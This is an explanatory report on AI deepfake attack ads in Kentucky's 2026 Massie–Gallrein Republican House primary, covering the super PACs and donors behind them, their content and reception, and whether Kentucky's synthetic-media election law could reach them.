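# The AI Deepfake Ads Against Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein in Kentucky's 2026 Republican Primary

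## What was this primary, and who paid for its advertising?

On May 19, 2026, Republican voters in Kentucky's 4th congressional district chose Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL endorsed by President Donald Trump, over their sitting congressman, Thomas Massie. The contest was the most expensive US House primary in history at that point, and outside groups on both sides spent part of the money on deepfakes of the opposing candidate.

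A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Two deepfake ads drew most of the attention in Kentucky. In April, a pro-Massie group called Kentucky 4th PAC ran AI video of Gallrein deserting Trump on a battlefield (the foxhole ad). About a month later, MAGA KY, a group founded by Trump's advisers, ran AI video of Massie checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen (the throuple ad, after its opening caption). The two ads were part of a national surge in AI political ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), a report from a university group that tracks political advertising, identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI in that election cycle up to late May, 20 of which had first appeared since the beginning of April. The project calls its count an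 underestimate because subtler uses of AI go undetected.

### The candidates and the calendar

In a primary, a party's voters choose its nominee for the general election in November. Kentucky's primaries are closed, so only registered Republicans could vote in this one. The 4th district covers northern Kentucky, including the suburbs across the Ohio River from Cincinnati, and it leans so heavily Republican that the party's primary usually decides who wins the seat. That held in 2026, when Gallrein won the general election on November 3, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Ed Gallrein wins election to U.S. House in Kentucky's 4th* (2026).

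Massie, an MIT-trained engineer with libertarian views, had held the seat since 2012. He had won it seven times by wide margins, as the local news site LINK nky noted, and took 76% of the vote in his 2024 primary. But he repeatedly clashed with Trump. He endorsed Florida governor Ron DeSantis for the 2024 presidential nomination, and by March 2025 Trump was calling for a challenger to Massie because of his votes on the federal budget. Massie then opposed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending law, over its effect on the national debt. He also objected to the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Later that year he forced a House vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which Trump resisted until it was clear that Congress would pass the measure.

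Massie also wanted to end military aid to Israel and called its campaign in Gaza a genocide. These positions drew a second, well-funded set of opponents.

The campaign against Massie began in late June 2025, before it had a candidate, when Chris LaCivita, who had co-managed Trump's presidential campaign, launched MAGA KY. The Hill's *Pro-Trump PAC targets Massie in first ad* quoted a statement in which LaCivita said the group was launched "for the specific purpose of firing Thomas Massie." Its first ad ran the same week, at the start of a $1 million airtime purchase, and showed Massie alongside images of Iran's supreme leader, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Almost a year later, MAGA KY used AI in the throuple ad to present the same idea, that Massie had gone over to Ocasio-Cortez's side.

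Trump endorsed Gallrein on October 17, 2025, and Gallrein entered the race four days later. He was a farmer and retired Navy captain who had served for three decades and lost a 2024 state Senate primary by 118 votes. Trump held a rally for him in March 2026. Kentucky 4th PAC registered on March 16, nine weeks before the vote.

### Why a candidate cannot withdraw a super PAC's ad

Both deepfakes came from super PACs, not the candidates' campaigns. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their ads with a candidate. They date from 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not limit contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures, according to USAFacts' *Super PAC definition*. An independent expenditure pays for a message that expressly calls for a named candidate's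 election or defeat and is not coordinated with any candidate. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, does not limit such spending, as its *Making independent expenditures* explains. But super PACs may not contribute directly to candidates or parties, and they must report their donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

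A super PAC makes its own ads, buys the airtime and decides when to stop running them. The candidate who benefits can denounce an ad in public and ask the group to pull it, but the group can ignore the request. The two sides also cannot privately agree on what should air, because federal law would then treat the spending as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. Gallrein's spokesperson circulated a statement calling on Massie to take down the foxhole ad. Massie had no power to do so, and Gallrein had none over the throuple ad, as WVXU's *AI deepfake ads attack Massie and Gallrein in Northern Kentucky GOP primary* pointed out.

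### How the footage gets made, and what it costs

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds random noise to a very large set of captioned pictures and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate the noise and so recover the original pictures. To produce a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, with the user's written description guiding each step. A well-known politician's face may appear so often in the training pictures, next to the politician's name, that typing the name is enough to reproduce it. Otherwise, the user uploads a few photographs and the system keeps the output close to the face in them. Video generators can show an event without any footage of it. They apply the same procedure to many frames together, which keeps a face steady as the person walks or turns, and many can animate a single still image.

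David Martin, co-founder of the ad-technology firm Adwave, told The Washington Times (2026) that a television spot that once required an agency, a studio and media buyers, and cost $10,000 to $15,000, can now cost as little as $50 and be ready to air the next morning. Martin is a vendor in this market, so his figures are a sales-side estimate, not a measurement. The savings also mattered little in this race, because MAGA KY spent more than $7 million, and $15,000 is about a fifth of one percent of that. Martin's own point was that cheap production opens television to candidates for mayor or sheriff. A rich super PAC could always afford to shoot an ad, but AI let it show a convincing likeness of its opponent in a scene for which no footage existed.

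### Who gave the money

Some of MAGA KY's donors were public long before the throuple ad aired. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pro-Israel billionaires spent over $1.5 million in 38 days*, MAGA KY's first $2 million came in the summer of 2025 from the hedge fund managers Paul Singer ($1 million) and John Paulson ($250,000) and from Preserve America PAC ($750,000). News reports usually list the $750,000 under the casino magnate Miriam Adelson's name because she is Preserve America's main funder.

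MAGA KY launched nearly $3 million of its ads in the final two weeks. WKMS's *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky’s Massie-Gallrein race* (2026), which drew on filings made in July, found that another committee, America 21 PAC, had largely financed that push. America 21 sent MAGA KY $4.4 million in all. Singer was the largest donor to both committees, giving them $3 million combined. His business partner Jonathan Pollock gave America 21 $1 million, as did The Conservative Record, a news site linked to the commentators Mark Levin and Glenn Beck. Stephen Schwarzman, who heads the private equity firm Blackstone, gave America 21 $400,000. MAGA Inc., a Trump-aligned committee whose top donor is Adelson, put $560,000 into MAGA KY in the final week. These figures are for the group as a whole and do not show how much went to airing the throuple ad.

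Kentucky 4th PAC did not disclose its donor until after the vote, so voters who saw the foxhole ad in April could not look up who had paid for it. The group's first FEC report, filed on April 15, covered the period up to March 31 and listed no receipts or spending. Its first contribution arrived on April 1. The next report, which would name the donor, was due on May 7, twelve days before the vote. The group filed it on June 3, two weeks after the vote and two days after the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog organization, complained to the FEC that it was missing.

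Kentucky 4th PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), dated June 10, shows that the group raised $6,728,250, of which $6,700,750 came from Tamarack Aspen, Inc. Five individuals gave the other $27,500, and the group refunded slightly more than that to contributors. It spent $6,698,000 on independent expenditures and ended with a balance of zero. It received the last $200,000 from Tamarack Aspen on May 18, the day before the primary.

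Tamarack Aspen's backers are still unknown. It is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can generally keep its donors private. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Supplemental Complaint* (2026), a lawyer in Dayton, Ohio, incorporated it in Delaware on March 13, three days before Kentucky 4th PAC registered. Its mailing address is a FedEx shipping center in Dallas, and the watchdog could find no website, office or activity apart from these contributions. The complaint alleges that Tamarack Aspen is a straw donor, meaning that it gave someone else's money in its own name, which federal law forbids. As precedent, it cites a 2017 settlement in which the American Conservative Union, also a 501(c)(4), and others agreed to pay $350,000 after the union had passed $1.71 million to a super PAC. The timing looks bad for Tamarack Aspen, but this is only an allegation. Even if the FEC upheld it, that would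 not in itself identify the source of the money, because the complaint doesn't suggest one.

Gallrein's side also had a mystery donor, Kua Ventures LLC. The Republican Jewish Coalition's super PAC, which spent mostly on positive ads for Gallrein, reported receiving $5 million from the company. Kua Ventures has a New Hampshire mailing address, but WKMS found no trace of it online. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee, the country's most prominent pro-Israel political group, largely funds United Democracy Project, the other big spender for Gallrein. On Massie's side, nearly all of Kentucky First PAC's money came from Protect Freedom PAC, which the Pennsylvania investor Jeff Yass largely funds. The Northern Kentucky Tribune's *Thomas Massie, facing opposition from Trump, gets a hand from billionaire megadonor* reported the first $1 million of that money in the fall of 2025.

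### How much they spent

Published totals for the race range from $25.6 million to $37 million because they have different cutoff dates and count different things. Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* used figures from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, as of May 11, eight days before the vote. At $25.6 million, the race had just passed the House primary record of $25.2 million, set by a Democratic contest in New York in 2024. WKMS used the groups' own FEC filings two months after the vote.

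| Spender | Supported | Ads to May 11, 2026 (AdImpact, in Axios) | FEC filings, July 2026 (WKMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGA KY | Gallrein | $5.6 million | $7.4 million |
| Republican Jewish Coalition | Gallrein | $4 million | $3.9 million |
| United Democracy Project | Gallrein | $2.6 million | $4.1 million |
| Gallrein campaign | Gallrein | $1.3 million | $3 million |
| Kentucky 4th PAC | Massie | $4.6 million | $6.6 million |
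| Kentucky First PAC | Massie | $920,000 | $1.4 million |
| Massie campaign | Massie | $5.6 million | nearly $9 million |
| All spenders | | $25.6 million | $37 million |

The figures in the last column are later, and for the two campaigns they include all spending, not just ads. The totals also include smaller groups, such as Make Liberty Win, which spent $1.1 million on digital and mail advertising for Massie.

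In Axios' count, Massie was behind, with $10.7 million supporting him against $14.3 million for Gallrein, but in the July filings the sides were nearly level, at more than $18 million each. Massie's side relied much more on his own campaign, while super PACs supplied about five-sixths of the money spent for Gallrein.

The best figure for advertising alone is $33 million for the whole primary, which the Wesleyan Media Project published on May 28, after the vote. It also uses AdImpact data and covers television, radio and digital ads. The final week accounted for almost $10 million, and outside groups paid for 77% of the advertising from May 11 onward. Adding the final week's spending to the $25.6 million figure from May 11 gives more than $33 million, probably because the earlier figure already included airtime that the groups had booked but not yet used.

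## What did the AI ads show, and how did each side respond?

Both ads used invented scenes to accuse their targets of betraying Trump. MAGA KY's ad presented Massie's alleged betrayal as a sexual affair, and Kentucky 4th PAC's ad presented Gallrein's as cowardice under fire.

### The throuple ad

The other two people in the ad's throuple, a romantic relationship between three people, were Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Ilhan Omar of Minnesota. Both belong to the Squad, an informal group of progressive House Democrats (Salon, 2026).

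The first words on the screen are "Thomas Massie caught in a throuple!", WVXU reported. A narrator repeats the line and adds that "he's cheating with the squad on the America First movement," according to WUKY's *Massie blasts AI ad as 'disgusting and defamatory'* (2026). The AI footage shows Massie holding hands with the two congresswomen, having dinner with them and checking into a hotel with them, and the ad implies that all three then go to a room. Some of the footage imitates security-camera video, and some imitates gossip-tabloid photographs. The shots of the three walking, dining and laughing looked realistic, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

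The narration quickly makes the affair a metaphor. "Cheating" suggests adultery until the end of the sentence, which names a political movement as the injured party. Later the narrator calls Massie's conduct "worse than adultery" and "a complete and total betrayal of President Trump and Kentucky conservatives," as The Washington Times quoted it. The footage that reporters described depicts the married congressman on a date with two women, with nothing to suggest the metaphor.

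The ad carried an AI label. WVXU quoted it as "This satirical ad was created with artificial intelligence" and reported that it appeared in white letters at the bottom of the picture. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Wildcard Deploys First Lady's Law to Blow Up GOP Attack Ad* has "using" instead of "with" and describes the label as small print, while the Examiner places it at the beginning of the ad. These accounts are consistent if the label appeared at the bottom of the opening shots. None of the three outlets reported how long it stayed on screen.

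### The foxhole ad

The foxhole ad contains at least two AI clips of Gallrein. In one, he looks scared and runs from a Trump rally. In another, he runs from a battlefield while Trump stays behind, shooting at unseen enemies. The narrator describes Trump as being in the foxhole and claims that "Woke Eddie Gallrein tucked his tail and ran."

The plainest difference between the two ads is that MAGA KY labelled its use of AI, while WVXU's reporters found no apparent notice in Kentucky 4th PAC's ad, which put its opponent's face into a fictional war. Yet MAGA KY's throuple ad, the more lurid of the two, is usually seen as the notorious one.

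### When and where they ran

FEC filings list the date and amount of a super PAC's payment and the company it paid, but they do not identify the ad. The first air dates therefore have to come from news reports and from what the filings rule out.

Kentucky 4th PAC reported no money before April 1, so it is very unlikely to have aired anything in March. It began reporting its spending against Gallrein on April 4, according to the Campaign Legal Center (2026). WVXU, writing in the week of a May 4 debate, said the foxhole ad had appeared "a month ago," which suggests the first days of April. The ad probably ran on television, where the group spent nearly all of its money. Kentucky 4th PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists a $750,000 television purchase dated April 13 and 15, on top of $950,000 already spent against Gallrein. The group made two more purchases in May,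 for $1.6 million and $1.56 million, according to its June filing. Any of these could have paid for the foxhole ad or for something else.

The throuple ad was public by Monday, May 4, fifteen days before the primary. Former Georgia representative Marjorie Taylor Greene posted about it on X that day, and Massie talked about it after the debate. WVXU called it new. Early voting was more than a week away, and the last two weeks of the campaign, when MAGA KY launched nearly $3 million of its advertising, were about to start. That money may have paid for much of the ad's airtime, but the published totals don't break down spending by ad.

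WVXU described both ads as on the airwaves but didn't name stations. The best guide to where MAGA KY ran its ad is its first ad, which it placed in June 2025 on Fox News and on broadcast stations in the Cincinnati and Louisville markets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The throuple ad also spread online, helped by people denouncing it, and by May 5 a conservative commentary site was calling it viral.

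### Other AI images in the race

An ad from Massie's own campaign also used AI, ending with a generated elephant, the Republican Party's symbol, with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap. The Washington Examiner's *Massie aligns his voting record with Trump in new ad* described the ad on April 29, 2026. Massie posted it on X and asked supporters for money to put it on the air. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* mentions the elephant next to the foxhole scene, which did not come from Massie's campaign.

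The elephant is an invented animal, so it isn't a deepfake, which would show a real person doing something that never happened. Massie's campaign did use AI imagery less than a week before he attacked MAGA KY for doing so. But that isn't much of a contradiction, because he was complaining about a false scene with his face in it, and nobody could mistake a cartoon elephant for evidence about anyone. Axios described AI use in the race as widespread on both sides but gave only these examples, so there may have been others that drew less notice.

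One of the ugliest ads of the campaign may not have used AI. Hold the Line PAC, a small group that spent $330,000 attacking Gallrein, ran a minute-long ad about Paul Singer, MAGA KY's largest donor. Singer is Jewish and has donated to LGBTQ causes. Axios reported that the ad showed him in front of a rainbow-colored Star of David and called Gallrein "bought and paid for by the LGBTQ mafia." Neither Axios nor WKMS described any of the ad as AI-generated.

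### What Massie had done

Nobody quoted in the coverage argued that the affair was real, and MAGA KY labeled the ad satirical. The serious accusation was that Massie had sided with the left against Trump. MAGA KY had made that accusation since its launch, when founder Chris LaCivita told NewsNation that Massie "prefers the politics and policy of AOC and the radical left," as The Hill reported.

Part of this is true. Massie was one of two House Republicans to vote against the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in May 2025, and he voted against the final version in July. He had also broken with Trump years earlier. In 2019 he voted with Democrats to block Trump's use of a national emergency to pay for the border wall. In March 2020 he tried to hold up Trump's $2 trillion coronavirus package by forcing members to return to Washington for a vote, and Trump called him a "third rate Grandstander."

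The link to the Squad is the misleading part. FactCheck.org reviewed these votes in *MAGA Ad Distorts How Massie Diverges from Trump* in the summer of 2025, after MAGA KY's first ad accused Massie of opposing tax cuts, the wall and a ban on publicly funded sex changes for minors. Massie had voted for Trump's 2017 tax cuts and wanted to extend them. He had also voted for more than $5 billion for the wall, co-sponsored a 2023 bill to provide another $15 billion, and opposed gender-affirming surgery for children. He opposed the 2025 act over the debt, and in the dispute over the wall he objected that Congress, not the president, should decide how to spend the money. Massie often voted the same way as Ocasio-Cortez on these bills, but for reasons she would mostly reject.

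So the political charge exaggerated a real record. MAGA KY could have made the same charge with a list of votes, as it had in 2025. Voters could have looked up those votes, but they had no way to look up the hotel lobby scene.

### What Gallrein had done

Massie's foxhole ad attacked Gallrein for changing his registration from Republican to independent in May 2016, shortly after Trump became the party's presumptive presidential nominee. Massie's campaign obtained the voter records and based the ad on them in March 2026, just before Trump came to the district to rally for Gallrein. According to the Washington Examiner's *Massie feuds with Trump-endorsed opponent over Gallrein's decision to ditch party label* (2026), the ad accused "Woke Ed Gallrein" of "a dereliction of his MAGA duty" and called him a "Trump traitor." Massie posted it with the claim that Gallrein had "abandoned President Trump,"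 as quoted in Raw Story's *Drama as Trump's pick to unseat rebel Republican*.

The March ad already contained much of the foxhole ad, including the nickname, the desertion and the military language. Because the March ad was public, Kentucky 4th PAC could have borrowed all of this without private contact with Massie. The group added the video, which turned a figure of speech about duty into a scene of a man running away from gunfire.

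Gallrein's campaign did not dispute the records, but said he had "briefly changed registration out of frustration with the broken system Congressman Massie created." He was out of the party for about five years and rejoined in June 2021, a date Trump gave in the Washington Examiner's *Trump defends Massie primary challenger for leaving GOP in past*. Trump defended Gallrein by saying he "still supported me, and strongly" while registered as an independent.

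On the eve of the primary, Trump went further, saying in a video transcribed in Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026) that Gallrein had left the party because he couldn't stand Massie and "couldn't stand how disloyal he was to your president." That can't be right as stated, because Barack Obama was president when Gallrein left in May 2016. The records don't fully support Massie's version either. They show when Gallrein left, and the timing is awkward for Gallrein, but they don't show why he left.

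Gallrein's military record does not support the battlefield scene. He was an Army Ranger as well as a Navy SEAL, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. *Ed Gallrein shows Northern Kentucky what he is made of*, a campaign profile in the Washington Examiner, says he had retired 12 years earlier. That was before Trump first ran for president, so Gallrein could not have deserted him while in uniform. The group was running the ad on behalf of Massie, who did not serve in the military.

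### Does "satire" fit either ad?

Satire uses exaggeration or open invention to ridicule someone and to make a point about something real. Both ads have a target and a point. What is in doubt is whether the invention is open, meaning that an ordinary viewer would see that the event on screen never happened. (Whether the word "satirical" protects an ad in court is a separate matter, and so is the evidence on how well people spot deepfakes.)

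MAGA KY has a decent case for the throuple ad. The premise is absurd to anyone who follows politics, since Massie is a libertarian conservative and Ocasio-Cortez and Omar are among the most left-wing members of the House. The exclamation mark and tabloid styling parody journalism that few people take at face value. The narrator also reveals the joke within seconds by naming the America First movement as the injured party. *Ad accuses Massie of being in a 'throuple' with Squad members* (2026), a conservative commentary in The Daily BS, called the ad viral and said it divided observers between those who saw a dirty smear and those who saw sharp, if juvenile, wordplay. Even Massie, who was furious about the ad, called it "so ridiculous."

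But all of this depends on the words. MAGA KY had the scene made to look like real security-camera footage, which a real exposé would offer as proof. Politicians do have affairs, so nothing in the pictures marks the scene as impossible. A viewer who has the sound off, or who doesn't recognize the two women, sees a story about a congressman caught at a hotel. The phrase "worse than adultery" is also ambiguous. It can mean that Massie's politics are worse than an affair would have been, or that he had the affair and then did something worse.

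The only sign that the scene in the throuple ad was invented was one line of small white type. If a newspaper cartoonist had drawn the same three people at the same reception desk, no one would have asked for a label, because the drawing would have been obviously invented. The ad's script is crude satire, but its footage is convincing fake evidence, even if the whole ad is called satire.

The word better fits the battlefield clip in the foxhole ad, although Kentucky 4th PAC apparently never used it. Viewers know that Trump has not been in a firefight beside Gallrein, so the scene is as obviously unreal as a cartoon. Its clear message is that Gallrein walked out on Trump when Trump needed support.

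There are two objections to it. First, Trump held a rally for Gallrein in March, a few weeks before the ad appeared, so the clip of a nervous Gallrein hurrying away from a Trump event shows something that could have happened. Second, Gallrein is a combat veteran, so someone can understand that the battle is fake and still think he ran from a fight at some point. The insult to Gallrein therefore works even on people who don't believe the scene, while the ad against Massie does damage mainly when people believe what it shows.

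### How the candidates and their allies responded

Massie gave his fullest answer on the evening of May 4, after a Kentucky Educational Television debate that Gallrein had declined to attend. He called the throuple ad "beyond the pale" and a sign that the other side was losing, and he thought it might backfire. He also called it "an insult to older voters who don't know that AI exists," and predicted that they would believe he had gone on a date with the two congresswomen. The ad could backfire with some voters and deceive others, and Massie kept to the second point. Online he wrote that the ad "reeks of desperation" and that its makers hoped older people would not recognize "an AI-generated lie." TheWrap's *Thomas Massie Says He Lost Republican Primary Over $25 Million MAGA Campaign* reports that he returned to the theme on NBC's *Meet the Press* after his loss.

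Massie's online post blamed "Woke Eddie's billionaire puppet masters." In an opinion piece for LINK nky, Mohapatra (2026) quotes the line as though Massie were attacking ads from Kentucky 4th PAC, but that group supported him. He was complaining about MAGA KY. The mistake is easy to make because both candidates had anonymous-sounding super PACs running AI videos for them.

Gallrein's side had made a similar complaint about the foxhole ad. A spokesperson shared a statement from Col. Walter Herd, a veteran from Simpsonville, Kentucky, who called the ad an "insult to all veterans" and wanted Massie to apologize and take it down. Herd said Gallrein had "continued to move to the sound of the guns for three decades." He called the ad a "Disneyland AI cartoon" that Massie "and his Democrat backers" had made to call Gallrein a coward and a traitor.

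Both men blamed the wrong people, or at least claimed more than anyone could show. Massie had a point about MAGA KY's funders, since billionaires supplied much of its money, but the group was independent of Gallrein's campaign. Herd treated the foxhole ad as Massie's own work, but it came from Kentucky 4th PAC, whose backers were unknown. The closest thing to evidence for the claim about "Democrat backers" surfaced after the primary. The Campaign Legal Center found that the PAC's treasurer had been treasurer of only one other federal committee, Progressive Century Project, which spent almost $590,000 on the 2024 Senate races in Wisconsin and Arizona. That is an odd link for a group supporting a conservative Republican, but a shared treasurer doesn't show who gave the money.

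Greene, a former Trump ally, defended Massie on the day of the debate. She wrote that he had "NEVER dined, held hands with, or intimately engaged with" the two congresswomen and suggested that the ad broke a federal law on intimate images. She urged him to sue everyone who circulated the video and the billionaires backing Gallrein. She had praised Massie's "Trump traitor" ad in March.

The groups that made the ads were much quieter. The Daily Beast asked MAGA KY for comment and reported no reply, and WVXU's account of the dispute includes no statement from either super PAC. MAGA KY used the likenesses of Ocasio-Cortez and Omar as well as Massie's, though neither woman was a candidate in Kentucky. The reports by WVXU, WUKY and The Daily Beast include no comment from either of them. When Axios wrote about the tone of the race, it quoted a statement from Gallrein's adviser Tim Murtaugh that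 did not mention AI. Murtaugh said that Massie's career was coming to a close and that "it's a shame to see him end his career this way."

The dispute also appears in a monitor of news reports about harm from AI, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy countries. The entry, *AI-Generated Deepfake Ads Target Kentucky GOP Candidates in Defamatory Political Attacks*, classes the case as an "AI incident," meaning that harm has already happened, rather than a hazard. But an AI system wrote the summary and the explanation for that classification, and the OECD cautions readers not to report the monitor's content as its official view. The explanation discusses only the video of Massie and presents defamation as established, though no court had ruled on it. The entry shows that the ads attracted attention abroad,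 but it carries little weight as a judgment on them.

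## Did Kentucky's deepfake law cover these ads?

Kentucky's deepfake law probably did not cover these ads. It has applied to deepfakes in election messages since March 2025, but its definitions seem to leave out most super PAC ads, and federal campaign law may keep the state from applying it to a race for Congress at all. A candidate who got past both obstacles could win only an order to add an AI label, and the throuple ad already had a label. No court is known to have ruled on the law, so lawyers could still argue most of these points either way.

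### How the legislature made the rule

Kentucky lawmakers first tried to regulate political deepfakes in 2024. A few weeks after a robocall in New Hampshire imitated President Joe Biden's voice, WUKY's *Kentucky bill takes narrow aim at deepfakes in political campaigns* (2024) described a bill on realistic media that falsely portrays candidates. The bill did not become law.

A year later two Republican state senators, Amanda Mays Bledsoe and Brandon Storm, included an election rule in a much larger bill, Senate Bill 4. Most of the bill governs how state agencies use AI, and only two of its six sections deal with elections. Section 4 added definitions to the election code, and Section 5 gave candidates a right to sue. Bledsoe told the Senate that the bill "creates safeguards to ensure AI does not undermine election integrity," according to Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky Senate passes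 bill* (2025).

Senator Gex Williams, a Republican from Verona, supported much of the bill but called Sections 4 and 5 "patently infringement on the free rights of a number of individuals." He meant candidates and ordinary users of X. Williams filed an amendment to remove those two sections. The Senate passed the bill with both sections intact on February 28, 2025, by 30 votes to 3, with Williams voting against it. The House passed its own version 86–10 on March 13, and the Senate accepted that version 33–4 the same day, according to the legislature's record of Senate Bill 4 (2025).

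Governor Andy Beshear signed the bill on March 24. It took effect immediately because legislators had declared an emergency. One reason they gave in *An Act relating to protection of information and declaring an emergency* was the need to protect candidates from "fraudulent misrepresentations of themselves and their issues."

The few Republicans who voted against the law came largely from the party's "liberty wing," WVXU reported. That faction is the closest to Massie's libertarian views, though he might have used the law against MAGA KY.

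### What a candidate could win

Section 117.322 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS), *Action against use of synthetic media in electioneering communication*, lets "any candidate for any elected office" sue if someone uses synthetic media to alter the candidate's appearance, actions or speech in an electioneering communication. Synthetic media is the law's term for manipulated audio or video of a real person, which is narrower than "deepfake." Electioneering communications are the class of election messages to which the rule applies.

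A candidate sues the ad's sponsor in the Circuit Court of the candidate's home county. Ocasio-Cortez and Omar, whose likenesses were also in the throuple ad, cannot sue under the law because neither lives in Kentucky. Stations and websites that merely carry the ad are generally not liable, unless they remove a label and fail to fix the problem when notified, or alter the ad so that it becomes synthetic media.

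The sponsor is normally whoever paid for the ad. But if the payer was acting as an agent for someone else or was reimbursed, the sponsor is the original source of the money. Gallrein could have sued Kentucky 4th PAC, which bought the airtime for the foxhole ad, but the group might have replied that someone else was the real sponsor, and nobody outside the group could check this in April and May. That defense might well have failed, because an ordinary donation is not a reimbursement, though it could have used up time before the primary.

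The candidate must prove the use of synthetic media by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim must only be more likely true than not, but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

A candidate who proves all this can get an injunction requiring a disclosure that is "clear and conspicuous" and placed "in a manner that is likely to be noticed by the user." The section does not provide for damages or taking the ad off the air. It leaves other remedies open, so a candidate could also sue for defamation, but would have to prove that claim separately. Kentucky's rule is mild compared with other states'. Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from a Washington law firm, counted more than 30 states with laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, and in most states the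 depicted candidate can sue the sponsor to get the ad taken down.

A sponsor that disobeys the order faces a penalty under KRS 121.990(3), in the state's campaign finance chapter. The section sets no penalty for running an unlabeled deepfake before an order. A super PAC could therefore leave the label off, wait for a lawsuit and add the label only if it lost.

The main financial risk is legal fees, which the court may award to "a prevailing party." That could be either side, so a candidate who sued and lost might have to pay the super PAC's fees. The section also encourages courts to decide such cases "expediently" but sets no deadline. Massie would have had fifteen days to get a ruling between the throuple ad's appearance and the vote.

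### Testing the ads against the definitions

KRS 117.001, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for chapter*, defines the key terms. The rule applies only if an ad meets every test in the table.

| Test in KRS 117.001 | Throuple ad, against Massie | Foxhole ad, against Gallrein |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to a candidate for a "state, county, city, or district office" | Open: he was running for the US House | Open, for the same reason |
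| Runs within 45 days before the primary | Yes | Yes, at least for its later airings |
| Reaches voters in that race | Yes | Yes |
| Is not an independent expenditure under KRS 121.015 | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Uses "generative adversarial network techniques" | Probably, under the law's own broad definition | Same |
| Is "realistic but false" | Probably | Rally clip probably; battlefield clip doubtful |
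| Gives a different impression from the "unaltered, original version" | Doubtful if there was no original recording | Same |
| Shows the person without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Lacks an adequate AI label | Open: it had a line of small type | Yes: it had no apparent label |

Both ads ran within the law's window, which opened on April 4, 45 days before the May 19 primary. The throuple ad came out a month after the window opened. The foxhole ad's exact starting date is uncertain, but WVXU described it as still on the air in early May.

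It is harder to say whether a seat in Congress counts as a "district office." In ordinary English it does, since Massie represented a district. KRS 117.322 also lets candidates for "any elected office" go to court, and the definitions in KRS 117.001 don't limit the word "candidate."

The super PACs' lawyers would answer that the phrase is standard in Kentucky law and usually refers to state and local offices. KRS 336.180, a definitions section of the state's labor law, describes electioneering communications in nearly identical terms and excludes anyone running for federal office from its definition of "candidate." KRS 117.001 itself mentions "any federal primary or election" in its entry on provisional ballots, so the legislature knew how to refer to federal elections and did not do so here. The phrase's history therefore supports the super PACs, although its plain wording supports the candidates.

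### The exclusion for independent expenditures

The biggest obstacle is an exception under which a communication is not an electioneering communication if it "constitutes a contribution or independent expenditure as defined in KRS 121.015."

That definition, reproduced in Justia's *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2025), covers spending on a communication that "expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate." The spender must also act "without any coordination, consultation, or cooperation with any candidate." That nearly describes what super PACs do, so the exception, read literally, exempts the kind of group that made both ads. The rule would still cover a candidate's own advertising, and outside ads that attack someone without telling people how to vote.

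A candidate could argue that these two ads belong in that last category. The lines that WVXU and other outlets quoted accuse Massie and Gallrein of betrayal but don't tell anyone how to vote. The full scripts might, though. Kentucky 4th PAC could also point to its federal filings, where it classed nearly all its spending as independent expenditures. Federal law, too, reserves that term for ads that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat.

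A better argument depends on the word "candidate," which KRS 121.015 defines as someone seeking "a nonfederal public office." Massie and Gallrein were seeking a federal office, so on this reading no ad about them can be an independent expenditure "as defined in KRS 121.015," and the exception does not apply to the House race.

The wording allows this argument, but the argument leads to odd results. A court would have to treat Massie as a candidate under the main definition and as a non-candidate under the exception. A super PAC could then run an unlabeled deepfake of someone running for governor but not of someone running for Congress. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted to protect its own members from super PACs less than it protected members of Congress.

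The legislature may not have intended to exempt super PACs either. The definition in the labor law has the same exception, but it matters little there because that law separately covers independent expenditures by name. KRS 117.322 covers only electioneering communications, so it doesn't cover anything the exception excludes. Senate Bill 4's drafters may have adapted an existing definition without noticing how much it would exclude.

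Judges would struggle to fix such a mistake. Until 2025, the definitions in KRS 117.001 applied "unless the context otherwise requires," a common phrase that lets a court depart from a definition where it makes no sense. Section 4 of Senate Bill 4 deleted the phrase.

### The software and the missing original

Even when the exception doesn't apply, the law covers an ad only if it contains synthetic media, defined as a recording that someone has manipulated with "generative adversarial network techniques." A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a method from 2014 that trains two neural networks against each other. One produces fake images, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Most current generators instead use diffusion, which doesn't involve a competing network.

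The statute defines a GAN as "a machine learning model that uses neural networks to develop new data" and to make more accurate predictions. That definition doesn't require anything adversarial, so a diffusion model easily fits it. Engineers use the term more narrowly, and under their usage a rule about GANs would miss most of today's deepfakes. But courts normally follow a law's own definition of a term even if specialists use it differently, so the candidates would probably win this point.

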